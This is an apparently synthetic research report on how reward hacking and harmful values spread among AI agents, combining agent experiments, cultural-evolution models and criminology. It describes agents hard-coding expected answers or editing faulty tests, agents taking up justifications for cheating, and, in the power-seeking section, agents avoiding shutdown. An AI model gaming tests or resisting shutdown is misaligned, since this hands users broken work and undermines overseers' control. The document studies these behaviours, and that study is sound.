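# The spread of harmful values and misconduct among AI agents through imitation and drift

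## What it means for values and misconduct to pass between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that no correct solution could pass every test, and told them not to cheat. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated anyway, compared with 94% of those that opened a file of their teammates' work and found a cheat marked as accepted.

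AI safety researchers study two processes by which harmful values and misconduct can spread among AI agents. In imitation, an agent becomes more likely to do something because it saw another agent do it. In value drift, the values that an agent or a group acts on change gradually, possibly without anyone intending it. Until recently, researchers mostly tested AI systems one at a time. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that getting each agent right in isolation does not guarantee that a population of them will behave well.

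### Agents, models and context

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In this report, an agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run code or send messages, and it works on a task with little step-by-step direction. One trained network, the base model, can run thousands of agents at once. Those agents differ mainly in their context, which is the text the model receives as input when it acts: instructions, messages, files and its own earlier output.

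*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's learning into four phases. Pre-training on web text gives the model language and some ability to reason. Supervised fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of worked examples, teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback moves its answers towards the ones people prefer. These three phases change the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The fourth, in-context learning, happens while the model is in use and leaves the weights unchanged. The model adapts to whatever is in its context, and the adaptation may disappear when the context does. An agent that copies another agent's cheating in the middle of a job has changed only in this temporary way.

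*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) defines alignment as ensuring that a model acts in accordance with its users' goals, reflects positive human values and stays reliable under uncertainty or attack. A misaligned agent acts on aims or values that conflict with those its developers and users intended. One much-studied form of misalignment is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tests agents on tasks that invite reward hacking. In one, the agent must write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, but a faulty test expects "yes" for 1900, which was not a leap year. An honest agent leaves that test failing and says so, while a cheating agent adds a line that returns the wrong answer for 1900 alone, or edits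 the test.

Misconduct includes more than reward hacking. Campedelli calls an agent's behaviour deviant when it departs from technical, social or ethical expectations, unlawful when it breaks codified rules, and criminal when it falls under criminal law. Two agents that jointly distort prices in an online market could be deviant without plainly breaking the law.

### Copied acts and adopted values

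An agent that copies an act repeats what it saw in a similar situation, whereas adopting a value changes an agent's choices in situations the example didn't cover. Here, "value" means a lasting tendency that shows in choices, so a language model can adopt one without holding beliefs as a person does.

To show adoption, an experiment would have to find the behaviour on a new task, after the example has left the agent's context, and with no reward for misbehaving. Each condition rules out a simpler explanation. The agent may just be continuing a pattern if the example is still in its context, or it may have discovered the behaviour by itself if misbehaving is rewarded.

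Vaid ran a follow-up that partly tests whether the influence of an accepted cheat persists. Agents that had seen one received a second problem with an empty team file, and 70% of them cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. But the second problem came in the same conversation, so the old cheat was still in the context. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from the text of the earlier cheat remaining in the context. The second problem also had a faulty test, so agents still had something to gain by cheating.

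Agents can also pick up a justification from one another, which is something between copying an act and adopting a value. Ozer and colleagues put a scripted teammate into a team chat, where it announced that it had written the expected answer straight into its code and that everyone does this. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% then described cheating in their own words as normal practice, compared with 3.4% when the teammate stayed silent. Several called it the norm of the team. These agents did more than copy the act, but this is weak evidence that they adopted a value, because they took up the justification during the same task and a model's written reasoning can omit what actually influenced its behavior.

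### Three senses of drift

Writers on AI agents use the word "drift" for several different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

*Random drift* is change by chance in how common a trait is. Suppose three of ten agents skip a safety check, and in every round each agent copies the habit of one agent drawn at random from all ten. On average three agents will skip the check in the next round, but the actual number can differ, and with probability $0.7^{10}$, about 3%, none will. Even though no agent prefers skipping, given enough rounds the habit will either disappear or spread to all ten agents.

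In *distortion in retelling*, a message changes a little each time one agent passes it to another, and the changes add up because each agent sees only the version it received. "Ask before you edit the tests" might become "avoid editing the tests" and then drop out of a summary altogether. Campedelli describes a similar but slower process in training. AI companies have begun to train models on text that other models wrote, and Campedelli derives formally that, without enough human text in training, the models' behaviour moves further and further from human behaviour. This result depends on the derivation's assumptions, and nobody measured the effect in working agents.

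*Drift within one agent* is change that comes from the agent's own experience and needs no other agent. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports tests of three models whose instructions conflicted with other values. The agents readily abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted drifting away from those values. The departures could build up gradually, and events in the environment could trigger them. Drift in this sense is movement away from a starting point, so it can be an improvement, as when an agent stops obeying an order to expose customers' data.

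Findings about drift also depend on whether a study measures individuals or the group. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulates societies of characters with assigned values. It measures drift by comparing a character's position in its first two conversations with its position over its whole history. With GPT-4o, the most stable model, only 1.9% of characters drifted even under the strict scoring. Yet the study found that repeated interaction can distort the society's overall distribution of values while individual drift rates look low. One possible explanation is that the baseline is taken after interaction has begun, so a character that departs from its assigned values in its first conversation counts as stable from then on.

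Criminologists use the word "drift" in a separate sense. The sociologist David Matza used it to describe a state between conformity and violation, in which a person is committed to neither.

### Why many agents may misbehave alike

Suppose an operator finds twenty agents that have all written expected answers into their code. Imitation could explain this, but at least three other causes would leave much the same trace in the logs.

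Agents may behave alike because they share a base model. Identical networks given the same task tend to do the same thing, even without contact. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, every agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Some of them had a cheating teammate, but none of those had opened the teammate's message. Agents on different base models can also resemble one another, because developers train them on overlapping data and towards similar human preferences. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that groups are still worth studying despite this uniformity, because even identically trained agents end up with different conventions and degrees of polarisation, depending on how they start and who talks to whom. This is a good reason to study interaction, but it does not show that interaction caused the behaviour in any particular case.

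Agents may also cheat alike because they share an incentive, as in Vaid's team experiment. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the file of teammates' work was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the difference from lone agents to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Part of the rise from 7% to 94% in the opening comparison is therefore not due to imitation. The closer comparison is with agents in the same teams whose file held only honest work, of whom 4% cheated.

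Selection can also make misconduct more common in a group. If cheating raises scores, an operator who keeps the agents with the best scores and retires the rest will end up with a larger share of cheats, even though no agent changed its behavior or saw another's work. Criminologists use the same word for a different problem, which is that people already inclined to offend may seek out friends who offend. This also brings offenders together without any influence between them.

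These causes can also combine, as when an incentive leads one agent to cheat and others then imitate it. To isolate imitation, an experimenter holds the model, the task and the reward fixed and randomly varies only what the agent sees of other agents. Ozer and colleagues did this with their scripted teammate, and Vaid did it in later experiments by planting the contents of the team file. Logs from working systems rarely allow such a comparison. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that these logs also suffer from interference, meaning that each agent's actions change the conditions the others face. This breaks an assumption behind the standard methods for estimating causal effects.

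### Three channels

Transmission, a broader term than imitation, covers any causal path by which one agent's trait makes the same trait more likely in another. There are three main paths.

Values and misconduct can pass between agents most directly through what they see while they work, such as a message in the chat or a colleague's code. The effect can end with the conversation. Agents also leave records in files and memory, such as notes to a successor, a code repository, or a log of past submissions. Later agents can read these after the agent that wrote them has shut down, so a single entry can reach many agents that never interacted with its author. The remaining channel is training data. If developers train a later model on what earlier agents produced, the earlier agents' traits can enter its weights, and the new model may then show them without an example in its context.

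The remedy depends on where the problem is stored. An operator can delete a message, or clean a file once the bad entries are identified, but removing a trait from a model's weights may take more training. According to Vaid, it is still an open question whether agents stay misaligned once an accepted cheat has entered their shared memory or the data used to train later models.

### From theories of crime to AI agents

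The idea that people learn misconduct from those around them is much older than AI. The American criminologist Edwin Sutherland, who rejected the view that criminality is inherited, published the final version of his theory of *differential association* in 1947. *Differential Association Theory*, a university textbook chapter by Rowan and McGuire, lists its nine propositions in full. The theory holds that people learn criminal behaviour by communicating with others, mainly within intimate groups. They learn techniques for committing crimes, as well as motives and rationalisations. A person becomes delinquent through an "excess of definitions favourable to violation of law", where a definition is an attitude that makes an act seem acceptable or not. The influence of each association depends on its frequency, duration, priority and intensity.

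Sutherland did not explain how the learning happens. Robert Burgess and Ronald Akers added reward and punishment as the mechanism in 1966, and by 1998 Akers had developed this into *social learning theory*. Rowan and McGuire's *Social Learning Theory* describes its four components: the company a person keeps, the definitions they hold, the rewards and punishments they have had or expect, and imitation. Imitation helps to start a behaviour but matters less for keeping it going. When Lee, Akers and Borg tested the theory on teenagers' drinking and marijuana use in *Social Learning and Structural Factors in Adolescent Substance Use* (2004), imitation was the only component that did not fit their statistical model of social learning.

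For AI agents, this suggests examining the justification that comes with a copied act and whatever marks the act as successful, as well as the act itself. It is uncertain whether the theory transfers to machines. Campedelli, a criminologist who proposes applying it to them, warns that machine learning is statistical and non-conscious, that agents lack guilt and empathy, and that they may imitate much faster and on a much larger scale than people. The intimate groups Sutherland described also have no obvious counterpart among AI agents. The agents that Ozer and colleagues tested, for example, had no history with the teammate that influenced them.

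Campedelli is also joint lead author, with Ferrarotti, of the January 2026 article, a position paper that reports no experiment. It brought the criminological argument into a general account of how AI agents learn from one another. Its table of benefits and risks includes the transmission or emergence of "harmful values or deviant behavior", for example "via imitation or drift". The paragraph explaining this entry discusses imitation and reinforcement, citing Akers, but does not define drift.

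Ferrarotti and colleagues do define the setting precisely. An *interactive learning system* is a set of $n$ models $M_1, \dots, M_n$, each of which learns by a rule of the form

$$h_i = f_i(d_i, e_i).$$

The learning function $f_i$ takes social information $d_i$ and an observation $e_i$ of the environment, and returns an internal state $h_i$, which the article also calls a hypothesis. Write $h(t)$ for the list of all the models' states at time step $t$, and $d(t)$ for the list of what each model receives from the others. An exchange function $\phi_t$ turns the current states into the information that goes out next, and each model then updates:

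$$d(t+1) = \phi_t(h(t)), \qquad h_i(t+1) = f_i(d_i(t+1), e_i(t+1)).$$

In a coding team, $h_i$ could be an agent's current plan, $e_i$ the result of its latest test run, and $\phi_t$ the chat and shared files through which agents see each other's plans. Every agent is both a source and a receiver. This distinguishes interactive learning from observation and imitation, where the roles are fixed. Someone who learns from a video, for example, cannot influence the person in it.

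The rival explanations correspond to different parts of these equations. Imitation acts through $d_i$. A common incentive affects all the agents through $e_i$, and a common base model makes the functions $f_i$ nearly the same. The equations don't represent selection, because the set of models never changes. They don't represent retraining either, unless the weights are counted as part of $h_i$.

$\phi_t$ does not distinguish between good and bad examples. Sutherland likewise argued that people learn crime through the same mechanisms as everything else they learn. The table by Ferrarotti and colleagues pairs its entry on harmful values with a matching benefit, the chance to embed ethical norms through imitation and interaction. Ozer and colleagues tested the effects of both good and bad examples. When a teammate was silent, 62.9% of agents cheated, compared with 66.2% when the teammate admitted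 cheating and 55.7% when it said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained this in its report.

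## Mathematical models of copying and drift

The equations of Ferrarotti and colleagues do not specify how an agent turns what it sees into what it does. Biologists, anthropologists and psychologists have worked out the consequences of several copying rules, mostly to study genes or human customs, and the rules lead to different predictions about what happens after one member of a group picks up a harmful habit. In most of the models below, an agent either has the habit, such as writing expected answers into its code, or lacks it. $N$ is the number of agents and $p$ is the share that have the habit.

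### Copying at random

The skipped safety check was an example of neutral copying, the standard model of random drift, in which every agent copies one agent drawn at random from the whole group.

If $k$ of the $N$ agents have the habit, each agent picks it up with probability $k/N$, so the expected number of carriers in the next round is again $k$. The actual number wanders until it reaches 0 or $N$, and then it stays there because only one option is left to copy. Let $u$ be the probability that the habit takes over. The expected number of carriers at the end is $uN$, and since the expected number never changes,

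$$uN = k, \qquad u = \frac{k}{N}.$$

A habit that starts with one agent in 100 therefore has a 1% chance of spreading to all of them. If three agents out of ten skip a safety check, there is a 30% chance that all ten will end up skipping it.

Most new habits disappear early. In a group of 100, the chance that nobody copies a lone carrier in the first round is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The few habits that take over do so slowly, in roughly $2N$ rounds for a group of size $N$, or 200 rounds here.

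A single harmful habit is less likely to take over a larger group, but a larger group also invents more of them. If each agent invents a new harmful habit with a small probability $\mu$ per round, a group of $N$ agents produces $N\mu$ of them per round on average, and each has a $1/N$ chance of taking over. Takeovers therefore begin at a rate of $\mu$ per round, regardless of group size.

### Copying the successful

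Agents that can see scores may prefer to copy whoever did well. In the Moran process, a model from population genetics, one agent at a time drops its current habit and copies another, and it is $r$ times as likely to pick any given carrier as any given non-carrier. The number of carriers can then go up by one, go down by one or stay the same. However many carriers there are, a step down is $1/r$ times as likely as a step up. The process is a gambler's walk with a loaded coin, and the chance that a single carrier ends up converting everyone is

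$$u = \frac{1 - 1/r}{1 - 1/r^{N}}.$$

As $r$ approaches 1, this becomes $1/N$, the neutral result. The table gives the chance for habits that others copy 10% less readily than the alternative, equally readily, and 10% more readily.

| Relative advantage $r$ | Group of 10 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 0.0003% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 14.8% | 9.1% |

In a group of ten, luck matters more than a small advantage, and even a habit that agents tend to avoid takes over about one time in seventeen. In a group of 100, such a habit has practically no chance. A habit with a 10% advantage is nine times as likely to take over as a neutral one in a group of that size, but it still does so only about one time in ten. If agents discover it on ten separate occasions, the chance that at least one discovery leads to a takeover is 61%.

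Luck averages out in very large groups. Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, describes individuals who now and then compare their own performance with that of a random other and adopt the better strategy. This leads to the *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. With only two strategies, a harmful one with payoff $\pi_H$ and an honest one with payoff $\pi_O$, the equation becomes

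$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(\pi_H - \pi_O).$$

The share follows an S-shaped curve: slow while carriers are rare, fastest at one half, and slow again when few agents remain to convert.

Payoff here means whatever leads others to copy a behavior, which may not be what the operator wants. If a faulty test scores a hack above honest work, agents are more likely to copy the hack, even though its output is worthless to the user.

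### Copying the majority

A conformist agent adopts a common habit more often than the habit's share of the group would suggest, and a rare one less often. The usual formula goes back to work that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the mathematical study of culture, published in 1985:

$$p' = p + D\,p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Here $p'$ is the share in the next round and $D$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of conformity. One way to read $D$ is as the fraction of agents that look at three others at random and do what most of them do, while the rest copy a single random agent. A majority of three random agents has the habit with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, and averaging over the two groups, weighted by their sizes, gives the formula.

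The factor $2p-1$ is negative when $p$ is below one half and positive when it is above. With $D = 0.5$, a habit held by 10% of agents falls to 6.4% and then to 3.8%, while one held by 90% rises to 93.6% and then to 96.2%. Conformity therefore protects a group's majority habit against a lone dissenter equally well whether that habit is honesty or cheating.

Real agents may respond to both success and numbers. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, combine the two in one equation. Writing $\delta$ for the habit's payoff advantage, scaled to lie between $-1$ and 1, and $\alpha$ for the weight on conformity, it is

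$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\big[(1-\alpha)\,\delta + \alpha(2p-1)\big].$$

With equal payoffs $\delta$ is zero, and what remains is the conformist formula. Setting the bracket to zero gives the share above which the habit grows:

$$p^* = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\delta}{2\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.2$, a cheat with no advantage ($\delta = 0$) spreads only once half the group uses it. With $\delta = 0.1$ the threshold falls to 30%, and above $\delta = 0.25$ the cheat can spread from a single agent. A grading flaw that rewards the cheat can therefore remove the protection that conformity gives an honest group.

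Henrich and Boyd assume that $\alpha$ is below 0.5 in people. Above that value, no beneficial new behavior could spread, and a common habit would stay common however much damage it did. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI agents stay below this limit. Researchers have fitted a related model, taken from the physics of magnets, to groups of language models.

### Contagion

So far every agent could copy every other, but in practice an agent's example reaches only those that read its messages or files. Epidemic models start from these contacts. If a carrier meets $c$ agents without the habit before it loses the habit or shuts down, and passes it on with probability $\beta$ each time, it produces on average

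$$R = \beta c$$

new carriers. Above one, the habit grows from each generation of carriers to the next. Below one it dies out, after reaching $1/(1-R)$ agents on average, counting the first.

Suppose an agent messages 20 others before its context is cleared, and each recipient has a 4% chance of copying its cheat. Then $R$, the average number of agents that copy the cheat from each cheating agent, is 0.8, and an outbreak reaches five agents on average. At 6%, $R$ is 1.2 and the cheat can spread through a large population, although about two out of three introductions still die out by chance.

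A shared record greatly increases the number of contacts. An entry in a common log that persuades only 1% of its readers has an $R$ of 2 if 200 agents read it and each persuaded agent leaves a similar entry for 200 more. An agent that hands over to a single successor has only one contact. If the seven-point rise in Vaid's handover test is used as a rough value for $\beta$, a carrier would need about 15 successors for the habit to sustain itself through handovers.

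The threshold assumes that each contact has an independent chance of passing on the behavior. If agents copy a cheat only after seeing several colleagues use it, almost none will copy the first agent to cheat, and the spread will look more like conformist copying.

### Chains of learners

The models above assume that an agent copies a habit whole or not at all. But an agent often sees only a few examples of another's work and has to infer the rule behind them. As each agent infers the rule from the previous agent's work, small errors can add up, causing drift in the sense of distortion in retelling.

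Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyse such chains for languages, where each generation learns from the utterances of the one before. Cognitive scientists have also applied the approach to colour terms and to the ways people sort objects into categories, as the simulation tutorial *Model 16* explains. Each learner begins with a *prior*, a probability $P(h)$ for every hypothesis $h$ about the rule. After seeing data $d$, it updates by Bayes' rule to the *posterior*

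$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

It then samples, which means that it adopts one hypothesis at random with these posterior probabilities, and produces data for the next learner.

Suppose that somewhere in the chain a learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. Its data then have the overall probability $P(d)$, and the next learner adopts hypothesis $i$ with probability

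$$\sum_d P(i \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid i)\,P(i) = P(i).$$

If one learner's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's will be too. As long as every hypothesis can eventually give way to every other, the chain also approaches the prior from any starting point. The prior affects every hop, while the first teacher contributes only one piece of evidence. Griffiths and Kalish point out that the chain is identical to Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method for sampling from complicated distributions.

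Their worked example has two languages, but it also applies to two rules for dealing with tests, "report a faulty test" and "write in the expected answer". Suppose the two rules lead to the same behaviour on half of all tasks, an agent departs from its own rule 5% of the time, and the agents' shared prior gives the honest rule a probability of 60%. Each agent sees one piece of its predecessor's work. If the first agent cheats, the second is honest with probability 36%, the third with 50%, the fourth with 56% and the sixth with 59%. A chain that starts with an honest agent also approaches 60%, but from above.

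If the prior gives cheating a probability of 5%, a long chain will end with about 5% of its agents cheating, whether or not the first agent was honest. The effect of the first agent's example fades, so a developer who wants a different result has to change the prior. That is a broad task, because Griffiths and Kalish use the prior for everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to adopt, including limited memory and what the learner knows from other domains. For an AI agent, it would include the standing instructions as well as the training. The assumption that all learners have the same prior is doubtful for people but close to literally true for copies of one base model working under the same instructions.

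The result depends heavily on learners sampling their hypotheses. If they instead adopt whichever hypothesis is most probable, the chain in the example settles at 95% honest agents rather than 60%, and would do so for any prior between 50% and 95%. A mild shared leaning towards either honesty or cheating becomes near-uniformity. Operators can move a language model some way between the two cases by changing its temperature, a setting that controls how often it chooses the most likely next word. The match is loose, because temperature acts on words and the theory is about whole rules.

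Perfect copying is another exception. If the two rules never produce the same behaviour and no agent makes mistakes, every learner identifies its teacher's rule with certainty, and the first agent's rule lasts forever. Agents that paste a file unchanged into the next agent's context come close to this case. The assumptions also fail when an agent learns from several predecessors, or from data that partly reflect what the environment rewards. In those cases, the prior alone no longer determines the chain's long-run behaviour.

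### Separating selection from change in transmission

A group's average can move because some members leave more successors than others, or because successors differ from the agents they learned from. George Price, a population geneticist, found an equation that separates the two. Let $z$ be a value measured for each agent, such as how often it cheats, and let $w$ be the number of agents in the next round that derive their value from it. With bars for averages over the group,

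$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The first term measures selection and is positive if agents with high $z$ leave more successors. The second is the average change in $z$ between an agent and its successors.

In a hypothetical group of ten agents, two cheat on 80% of tasks and eight cheat on 10%, so the average is 24%. The operator makes two successors from each frequent cheater, because their scores are high, and one from each of six others. New instructions make every successor cheat five percentage points less than its predecessor. Selection adds 14 points to the average and transmission removes five, so it rises to 33%. A study that only compared successors with their predecessors would find an improvement, even though the group as a whole cheats more.

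The equation is true by definition, so it makes no predictions without a copying rule. It also does not distinguish imitation from an operator's choice of which agents to keep, because $w$ includes the effects of both. It is useful for recording how a population changes, and it can be applied at more than one level. Richerson et al. (2003) follow Price in holding that heritable variation can exist at any level of organisation, and they use "group selection" to mean selection at any level above the individual. A company that copies its highest-scoring teams of agents would be selecting among groups, even if no agent within a team imitated another.

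### Norms held in place by punishment

A harmful habit can also persist because group members punish those who depart from it. The best-known result of *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) is that if enough members penalise whoever breaks a rule, members do better by following it, whatever the rule is.

The model of Henrich and Boyd makes the reason visible. Following the norm costs an individual $C$ and brings the group a benefit $B$, which everyone shares equally. A share $p_1$ of the $N$ members are punishers. Each takes $\rho$ from every violator but forgets to with a small probability $e$. Following the norm then pays if

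$$N p_1 (1-e)\,\rho > C.$$

$B$ does not appear in the inequality because violators receive the same share of it as everyone else, so the inequality would be the same if $B$ were zero or negative. In a team of coding agents, the norm could be that every visible test must pass, and reviewing agents could punish violations by rejecting any submission with a failing test. An honest agent that leaves a faulty test failing would then have its submission rejected, even if the norm is useless to the user.

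But punishers also lose something by punishing, so individuals do better if they follow the norm and leave punishment to others. One answer is to punish those who fail to punish, then those who fail to punish them, without end. Henrich and Boyd, one of whom had co-written the 1992 paper, objected that this "seems like a mathematical trick". They replaced the endless series with a weak tendency to copy the majority. Once nearly everyone follows the norm, punishers rarely have to punish and lose little, so this tendency is enough to preserve them. The conformity needed is about $e\varphi/\rho$, where $\varphi$ is what a punisher loses by punishing once. If punishers forget 1% of the time and lose half as much by punishing as the punished do, $\alpha$ has to exceed only 0.005. It would have to exceed 0.5 to preserve, without any punishment, cooperation that leaves the cooperator worse off.

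Fowler disputes the claim that punishment can uphold "anything else". In his model, people may also stay out of the joint activity and receive a fixed payoff $\sigma$ elsewhere. Contributors give up $c$ and add $b$ to the common good. Without punishment, the population cycles. Contributors displace those who stay out, free riders displace the contributors, and once nothing is left to share, staying out gives the highest payoff again. Punishers can break the cycle and take over only if $b - c > \sigma$, which means that a group that follows the norm does better than people on their own. Punishment could then uphold only norms that benefit the group.

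People sometimes enforce norms that fail this condition. In *Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms* (Abbink et al., 2017), participants played an investment game in which every contribution made both the contributor and the group poorer. They contributed more when they could punish one another, and the group earned less. In a second experiment, most participants judged it socially inappropriate to contribute nothing, even though contributing nothing was best for everyone.

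Fowler's condition offers even less protection among AI agents. An agent assigned to a team usually cannot leave it, so the situation is again the one Boyd and Richerson described. Where agents can leave, the condition compares only the agents' own payoffs. A shared practice of gaming a test would meet the condition because it raises every member's score, and the comparison leaves out the harm to the user who receives the broken code.

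### The memetic spread of power-seeking

In 2022 a team of self-described non-experts at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to apply ideas about cultural evolution to AI. They started with memetics, the theory that ideas and behaviours, or *memes*, are replicators that compete to spread much as genes do. Their boldest claim was that a single power-seeking agent could pass its tendencies to all the agents around it, and that these tendencies could keep spreading after the original agent was removed.

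The team defined power-seeking as acting to keep as many future options open as possible, for example by avoiding shutdown. In their account, one agent can imitate another only if it can map the sequence of situations it observes onto situations it could be in itself, and it will do so only if the mapped sequence would bring a high reward by its own standards. A power-seeking agent has more possible courses of action than other agents do. The team inferred that observers are therefore more likely to find behaviour they can imitate, and that the behaviour they copy will tend to keep their own options open too.

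In making this inference, the team confuses what an agent could do with what it does. An observer sees one course of action from a power-seeking agent, as it does from any other, and can't copy options the agent never uses. The team also ignores rewards when working out which agents are easiest to imitate, although its own definition makes imitation depend on them. An agent that copies a single act, such as keeping a spare login, may have no general tendency to gather power. Even if the rest of the argument is granted, the claim that the tendency reaches every agent is unsupported, because the team didn't calculate how many agents each carrier would convert.

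The contagion threshold provides a better argument for the same conclusion. An agent that avoids shutdown stays active longer and has more contacts, which raises $c$ and therefore $R$. Keeping options open is also useful for many goals, so observers with different goals could all be more likely to copy it. Experiments could measure the quantities that both points depend on, and neither point makes the spread inevitable.

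The team also proposed a model in which an agent has a growing set of known strategies, and its surroundings, not the agent, determine which one it uses next. The agent's actions affect what it sees, which adds to the strategies it can use later. An agent with bad aims might therefore behave well only because it never came across a harmful strategy. In a chain of sampling learners, by contrast, the starting point stops mattering. But the model doesn't limit how the surroundings determine the next strategy, so it is compatible with almost any sequence of behaviour.

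### Telling the models apart

One group's history is rarely enough to identify which process was at work. Success-biased copying and contagion both produce S-shaped growth, as does conformity once a habit has passed its threshold. The models differ more clearly in the outcomes they predict across many similar groups and in how those groups respond to an experimental change.

| Process | Pattern across many groups | Revealing change |
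|---|---|---|
| Neutral copying | Shares wander apart, but their average stays where it began | Changing the scores has no effect |
| Copying the successful | The better-scoring habit rises in most large groups once it is established | Removing its advantage in score stops the rise |
| Conformity | Groups end near 0% or near 100%, depending on where they started | A small disturbance fades, and a large one flips the group |
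| Contagion | Most introductions fail and a few spread widely, along lines of contact | Cutting contacts until $R$ is below one ends the spread |
| Chains of sampling learners | Chains with opposite first examples reach the same mix | A new first example has no lasting effect, but a new base model does |
| Punishment | Nearly all comply, and those that don't pay for it | Ending the penalties weakens the norm, unless conformity holds it up |

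Neutral copying is the easiest model to reject, because it predicts the size of the fluctuations as well as their lack of direction. With N agents and a current share p, the next round's share has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For 100 agents and a share of 50%, this is five percentage points, so chance copying would be very unlikely to produce a jump to 70% in one round. Researchers have tested the neutral model on records of real agents.

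The comparison also needs groups whose members cannot see one another, to rule out a shared base model or a shared incentive.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models give an agent a fixed chance of copying, or one that depends only on scores and head counts. But a language model reads what it might copy, and can recognise another agent's shortcut as cheating and refuse it, report it or repair the code. The same exposure can therefore spread the habit in one group and suppress it in another. Ozer and colleagues found such a response to the content of a teammate's message. To capture this, $\beta$ and $r$ would have to depend on the wording of the example, the justification given for it and the agent's existing instructions.

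The iterated learning model comes closest to including reasoning, because its learners infer which rule their teacher followed. But they then follow that rule without judging whether it is a good one.

Reasoning can also spread misconduct in ways that the mathematical models miss. An agent that sees a colleague hard-code an expected answer may conclude that nobody checks the code, and then edit the tests or invent a different exploit. A model that tracks only hard-coding would record no transmission, even though one agent's misconduct caused another's. Copies of the same base model also reason alike, so a hundred of them that read the same file may all reach that conclusion at once, but the simple formulas for random copying and contagion treat each agent's response as independent.

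## Studies of copied misconduct among people

The models of copying assume a value for the chance that one individual copies another. Researchers have tried for decades to measure this chance in people. Their main obstacle is *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to form ties, which means that offenders may have become friends because they were already alike.

### Influence or choice of friends

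Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have followed Joey's example. They may instead have met through a love of roller coasters, and the thrill-seeking behind it may have led both to jump. Or the bridge may have been collapsing, which made jumping safer than staying. Holding Joey back would have stopped Ian only in the first case, but an observer who sees only that both friends jumped can't tell the three cases apart.

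Their general argument is that a friend's past behaviour predicts a person's later behaviour even if neither influences the other. The friend's past behaviour is evidence of the friend's hidden traits. Because friends resemble each other, those traits are evidence of the person's own traits, which affect what the person does next.

A made-up example shows how large the illusion of influence can be. Suppose half of all teenagers are thrill-seekers, who have a 40% chance of shoplifting in any given year, and the rest have a 10% chance. Everyone's best friend is of the same type, and nobody influences anybody. Of the teenagers whose friend shoplifted last year, 34% will shoplift this year, compared with 22% of those whose friend did not. Even among teenagers who did not shoplift last year themselves, the figures are 32% and 19%, because one year's behaviour is too rough a measure of thrill-seeking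 to remove the gap.

More data of the same kind would not help either, because influence and hidden similarity can produce identical records. Shalizi and Thomas conclude that researchers have to measure either the traits behind the friendships or the traits behind the behaviour, or else make strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) argues that the first option is unlikely to work, because network data rarely include enough about why people became friends. It adds that friends share surroundings, which can change them both at once.

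Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who studied the apparent spread of obesity among friends, had proposed a way to tell influence apart from shared traits or surroundings. If Ann names Beth as a friend but Beth doesn't name Ann, influence should run mostly from Beth to Ann, whereas shared traits or surroundings should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of them, the estimates still showed the difference between directions that was supposed to reveal influence, because people named as friends differed systematically from those who named them.

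The opposite mistake is also possible. In another of their simulations, people copied random neighbours in a network where most ties were between people of the same type. Their choices were unrelated to type at first but became associated with it, although type had no effect on choice. A researcher surveying such a population could attribute to character the choices that people had copied.

### Troubled teenagers treated in groups

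One solution is for researchers to decide who spends time with whom. In *When Interventions Harm*, Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) reviewed two experiments meant to help young people at risk of delinquency, and concluded that bringing such teenagers together could make their behavior worse. They attributed the harm to *deviancy training*, in which teenagers reward each other's talk of rule-breaking with laughter and attention.

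The first experiment, the Adolescent Transitions Program, involved 119 high-risk teenagers. For twelve weeks, some attended a group for teenagers, some had parents who attended one, some families did both, and the rest received only videotapes and written material, according to the American Psychological Association's *Group interventions for troubled adolescents* (1999). Smoking and teacher-reported delinquency rose among those in the teenage groups, and both were still elevated three years later.

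The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began in Massachusetts in the 1930s. Counsellors visited boys at home about twice a month for five and a half years, while matched boys received nothing. Among boys sent to summer camp more than once, bad outcomes later in life outnumbered those of their matched controls by ten to one. But Gottfredson (2010) points out in *Deviancy training* that boys were chosen for camp after the random assignment. Counsellors may have picked boys who were already in trouble, which would bring back the selection problem that the experiment was meant to avoid.

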